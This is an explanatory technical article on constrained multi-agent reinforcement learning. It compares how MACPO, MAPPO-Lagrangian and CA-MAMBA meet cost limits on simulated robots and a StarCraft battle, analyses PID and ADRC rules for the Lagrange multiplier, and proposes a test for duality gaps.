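A low cost early in training may mean only that the agents have not yet learned the task. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (Shmueli and Shperberg, 2026) tested this on simulated robots whose joints were divided among agents. In "Ant 2×4", for example, two agents each control four joints of a four-legged robot. Each step in which the robot exceeds a speed limit adds 1 to the team's cost, which may total at most 25 per run.

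| Robot | Method | Reward at 1 million steps | Cost | Reward at 10 million steps | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant 2×4 | MACPO | 268 | 0.2 | 798 | 10.5 |
| Ant 2×4 | MAPPO-Lagrangian | 439 | 0.1 | 1,580 | 1.4 |
| Ant 4×2 | MACPO | 374 | 0.3 | 1,287 | 23.6 |
| Ant 4×2 | MAPPO-Lagrangian | 562 | 0.3 | 1,866 | 0.1 |
| HalfCheetah 2×3 | MACPO | 207 | 0.0 | 1,374 | 22.0 |
| HalfCheetah 2×3 | MAPPO-Lagrangian | 791 | 0.2 | 1,141 | 0.0 |

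(The figures are means over three runs, or two for MACPO on HalfCheetah, a two-legged robot.)

After a million steps, both MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian looked almost perfectly safe, but the robots were too slow to break the speed limit. Shmueli and Shperberg attribute the low costs to "an undeveloped gait". As MACPO learned to run, its costs rose towards the limit of 25 but stayed below it. MAPPO-Lagrangian succeeded on the Ant robots, learning to run with hardly any violations. When the limits were tightened to 0.2, 1 and 5 for the three robots, MAPPO-Lagrangian again met all of them after 10 million steps, while MACPO met only the limit of 5.

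On HalfCheetah, however, MAPPO-Lagrangian used none of its cost budget, although a learner without any penalty had costs of around 400. When the limit matters this much, an optimal policy uses the whole budget. Shmueli and Shperberg's own method, CA-MAMBA, found a better policy, which earned 2,527 at a cost of 16.6 after only a million steps. The comparison doesn't show whether MAPPO-Lagrangian's multiplier was too high or its policy search too slow.

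CA-MAMBA trains the agents mostly inside a learned simulator that predicts each agent's cost as well as the reward. This reduces interactions with the real system but did not make those interactions safer. On Ant 2×4, the average cost reached 83 after 800,000 steps, then fell back to 17, and the total excess cost over the first million steps was larger than MACPO's.

### A multiplier that rises too slowly

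CA-MAMBA missed the tighter limits, and Shmueli and Shperberg traced the cause by changing only the rule for the multiplier. The algorithm rescales reward and cost advantages to the same spread, so a multiplier of 1 gives them equal weight. These are the results on HalfCheetah with a limit of 5, over three runs per rule:

| Rule for the multiplier | Reward | Cost | Runs within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
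| Fixed at 0 | 2,683 | 473.7 | 0 of 3 |
| Learned from measured cost, starting near 0 | 1,974 | 18.2 | 1 of 3 |
| Learned from measured cost, starting at 1 | 2,266 | 4.0 | 2 of 3 |
| Learned from simulated cost | 1,971 | 29.1 | 2 of 3 |
| Fixed at 1 (two sets of runs) | 1,954 and 1,985 | 0.6 and 2.4 | 6 of 6 |

A fixed multiplier of 1 met the limit with about the same reward as the learned one, so the agents could represent a suitable policy and the cost estimates were good enough to train it. The learned multiplier rose too slowly to meet the limit, and a duality gap isn't needed to explain the failure. The multiplier is updated four times per run with a step size of $10^{-5}$, and a million interactions amount to about 1,000 runs. Over those runs, an average excess of 13 would raise it by only about 0.5.

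Faster updates, however, reduced the reward. With a step size ten times larger, the team met the limit of 5 but earned 25% less reward. Under the looser limit of 25, which the slow multiplier already met, the larger step cut the reward by 55%. A multiplier fixed at 1 also kept the cost at less than half of the looser limit, as expected, since its penalty doesn't depend on the limit.

Errors in estimating cost also had a measurable effect. In 17 of 18 runs, CA-MAMBA's simulator predicted lower costs than the team then incurred. In the two settings with the normal learned multiplier, its predictions were about a third too low. At least in the StarCraft battle described below, the main error was in predicting what would happen next, not in estimating the cost of the current step. Because the simulated costs are too low, a multiplier that follows them stops rising too early. On HalfCheetah with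 a cost limit of 25, training with such a multiplier ended with an average cost of 87, compared with 16.6 when the multiplier followed measured costs, although the runs varied widely.

The second test was a StarCraft battle of eight units against eight, with one agent per unit. The cost was the number of units lost, plus the number of survivors if the battle ended with enemies still alive. The cost limit was zero.

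| Rule for the multiplier | Units lost | Battles won |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0 | 5.28 | 63% |
| Learned from simulated cost | 2.49 | 95% |
| Learned from measured cost | 2.05 | 95% |
| Fixed at 1 | 1.75 | 97% |
| Fixed at 5 | 8.00 | 0% |

With a multiplier of 5, the agents learned to avoid fighting, ran out of time and incurred the full cost. No rule met the limit. A duality gap is an implausible explanation, because finite problems have no gap when the limit is zero. Either training failed to find a policy without losses or no such policy exists, and the experiment doesn't show which. In 12 settings of this kind with limits above zero, MAPPO-Lagrangian met the limit in 8 after 5 million interactions, while MACPO met it in 5.

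### Feedback control of the multiplier

The ordinary multiplier update adds up past excess costs, which engineers call integral control. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, added two terms to reduce oscillation in single-agent learning. With the excess $e_t=C(\pi_t)-d$, the PID rule is

$$\lambda_t=\max\Big\{0,\;K_P\,e_t+K_I\sum_{\tau\le t}e_\tau+K_D\,(e_t-e_{t-1})\Big\}.$$

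The proportional term reacts to the present excess and the derivative term to its latest change.

The example with the risky and the safe action shows why this can help. Suppose the agent learns gradually, so that the probability of the risky action changes at the rate $a(1-\lambda)$ for some learning speed $a$. In continuous time, and away from the points where the probability or the multiplier reaches its bounds, the integral term alone gives $e''=-aK_I\,e$. This is the equation of a spring without friction, so the cost swings around its limit forever. Adding the proportional term gives

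$$e''=-aK_P\,e'-aK_I\,e,$$

and the new term acts as friction. (A derivative term would multiply the left side by $1+aK_D$, which in this example only slows the response.)

The gains need tuning. According to the documentation in *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a set of environments and algorithms for safe learning, too large a proportional gain makes the multiplier oscillate, and too large a derivative gain makes it overreact to noise. If the multiplier starts too low, the agent takes longer to explore safe policies.

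Shmueli and Shperberg's multi-agent tests of PID had mixed results. On the two Ant robots with tight limits, PID gave the lowest costs of the three multiplier rules they tried for CA-MAMBA, but still exceeded both limits. On HalfCheetah, its average cost was 6.1 in one set of runs and 5.2 in another, just above the limit of 5. With the same controller gains, the agents never won a battle in StarCraft. With $K_P=1$ and eight units lost, the proportional term alone sets the multiplier to 8, and the multiplier passed that value within 600 interactions, before the agents had learned to fight.

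Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, took a further technique from control engineering, active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). (This is not the group behind Def-MARL.) Their rule replaces the fixed limit with a moving target $r$, which starts at the current cost and glides down to $d$. It also estimates, from the observed costs, the disturbances caused by noise and by the changing policy. Written out, the multiplier is

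$$\lambda=(k_p+\omega k_d)(C-r)+(k_d+\omega)(C'-r')+\omega k_p\!\int(C-r)\,dt-r'',$$

where $k_p$, $k_d$ and $\omega$ are gains. If the target stays fixed at the limit, this is a PID rule. The estimate of disturbances therefore adds no new kind of term. What is new is the moving target, together with a procedure that adjusts $\omega$ during training.

The evidence for ADRC comes from single-agent experiments. The table shows how often the cost exceeded its limit during training in two simulated driving tasks, for two underlying learning algorithms.

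| Task and algorithm | Plain multiplier | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarPush, PPO | 68% | 62% | 42% |
| CarPush, TD3 | 81% | 70% | 41% |
| RacecarGoal, PPO | 81% | 72% | 47% |
| RacecarGoal, TD3 | 75% | 73% | 71% |

ADRC had the lowest violation rate in every row, but the improvement in the last row was negligible. In a separate RacecarGoal test, removing the moving target raised the rate from 33% to 65%, and turning off the adjustment of $\omega$ raised it to 54%. The rate still depended on tuning, with $k_p$ values of 0.01, 0.1 and 1 giving 20%, 33% and 70%. Zhang and colleagues call the method robust because even the worst of these rates was below PID's 79%, but their PID baseline might also have improved with other gains.

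These results support the view that the multiplier's dynamics cause many constraint violations even when only one agent is learning. They don't show that ADRC would help a team, where each agent's cost also changes as its teammates learn. Smoother multiplier updates wouldn't remove a duality gap, because the gap doesn't depend on the update rule.

### How to test for a duality gap

None of these experiments measures a duality gap, because the best attainable reward is unknown in tasks of this size. Oscillating policies are not evidence of a gap either, since a single agent with the ordinary update can also oscillate.

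A more direct test would add a random number to the agents' observations at the start of each run. In one version, all agents would see the same number, and in the other, each would see a different one. Both versions have the same number of inputs and the same amount of added noise, but only the first lets the agents correlate their choices. If the agents that shared a number earned clearly more reward within the same limits, and this advantage disappeared when the limits were removed, a duality gap would be the likely reason. A null result would be weaker evidence, because the agents might fail to learn how to use the signal.

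Shmueli and Shperberg came close to running such a test by accident. They acknowledge that the Lagrangian approach may be inexact for independent agents, and they avoid claims that depend on it being exact. But the agents in CA-MAMBA exchange messages before they act. These messages contain the agents' previous actions and randomly sampled internal states, so they can provide shared randomness as well as information. When Shmueli and Shperberg switched off the messages while the agents acted, the reward on HalfCheetah fell from 2,527 to 982 and the average cost rose from 16.6 to 64.4, with very large differences between runs. The results on Ant 4×2 barely changed. The loss on HalfCheetah could come from missing information, from missing shared randomness, or from the agents still having trained with messages inside the simulator. Training without messages but with a common random number would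 help separate these explanations.
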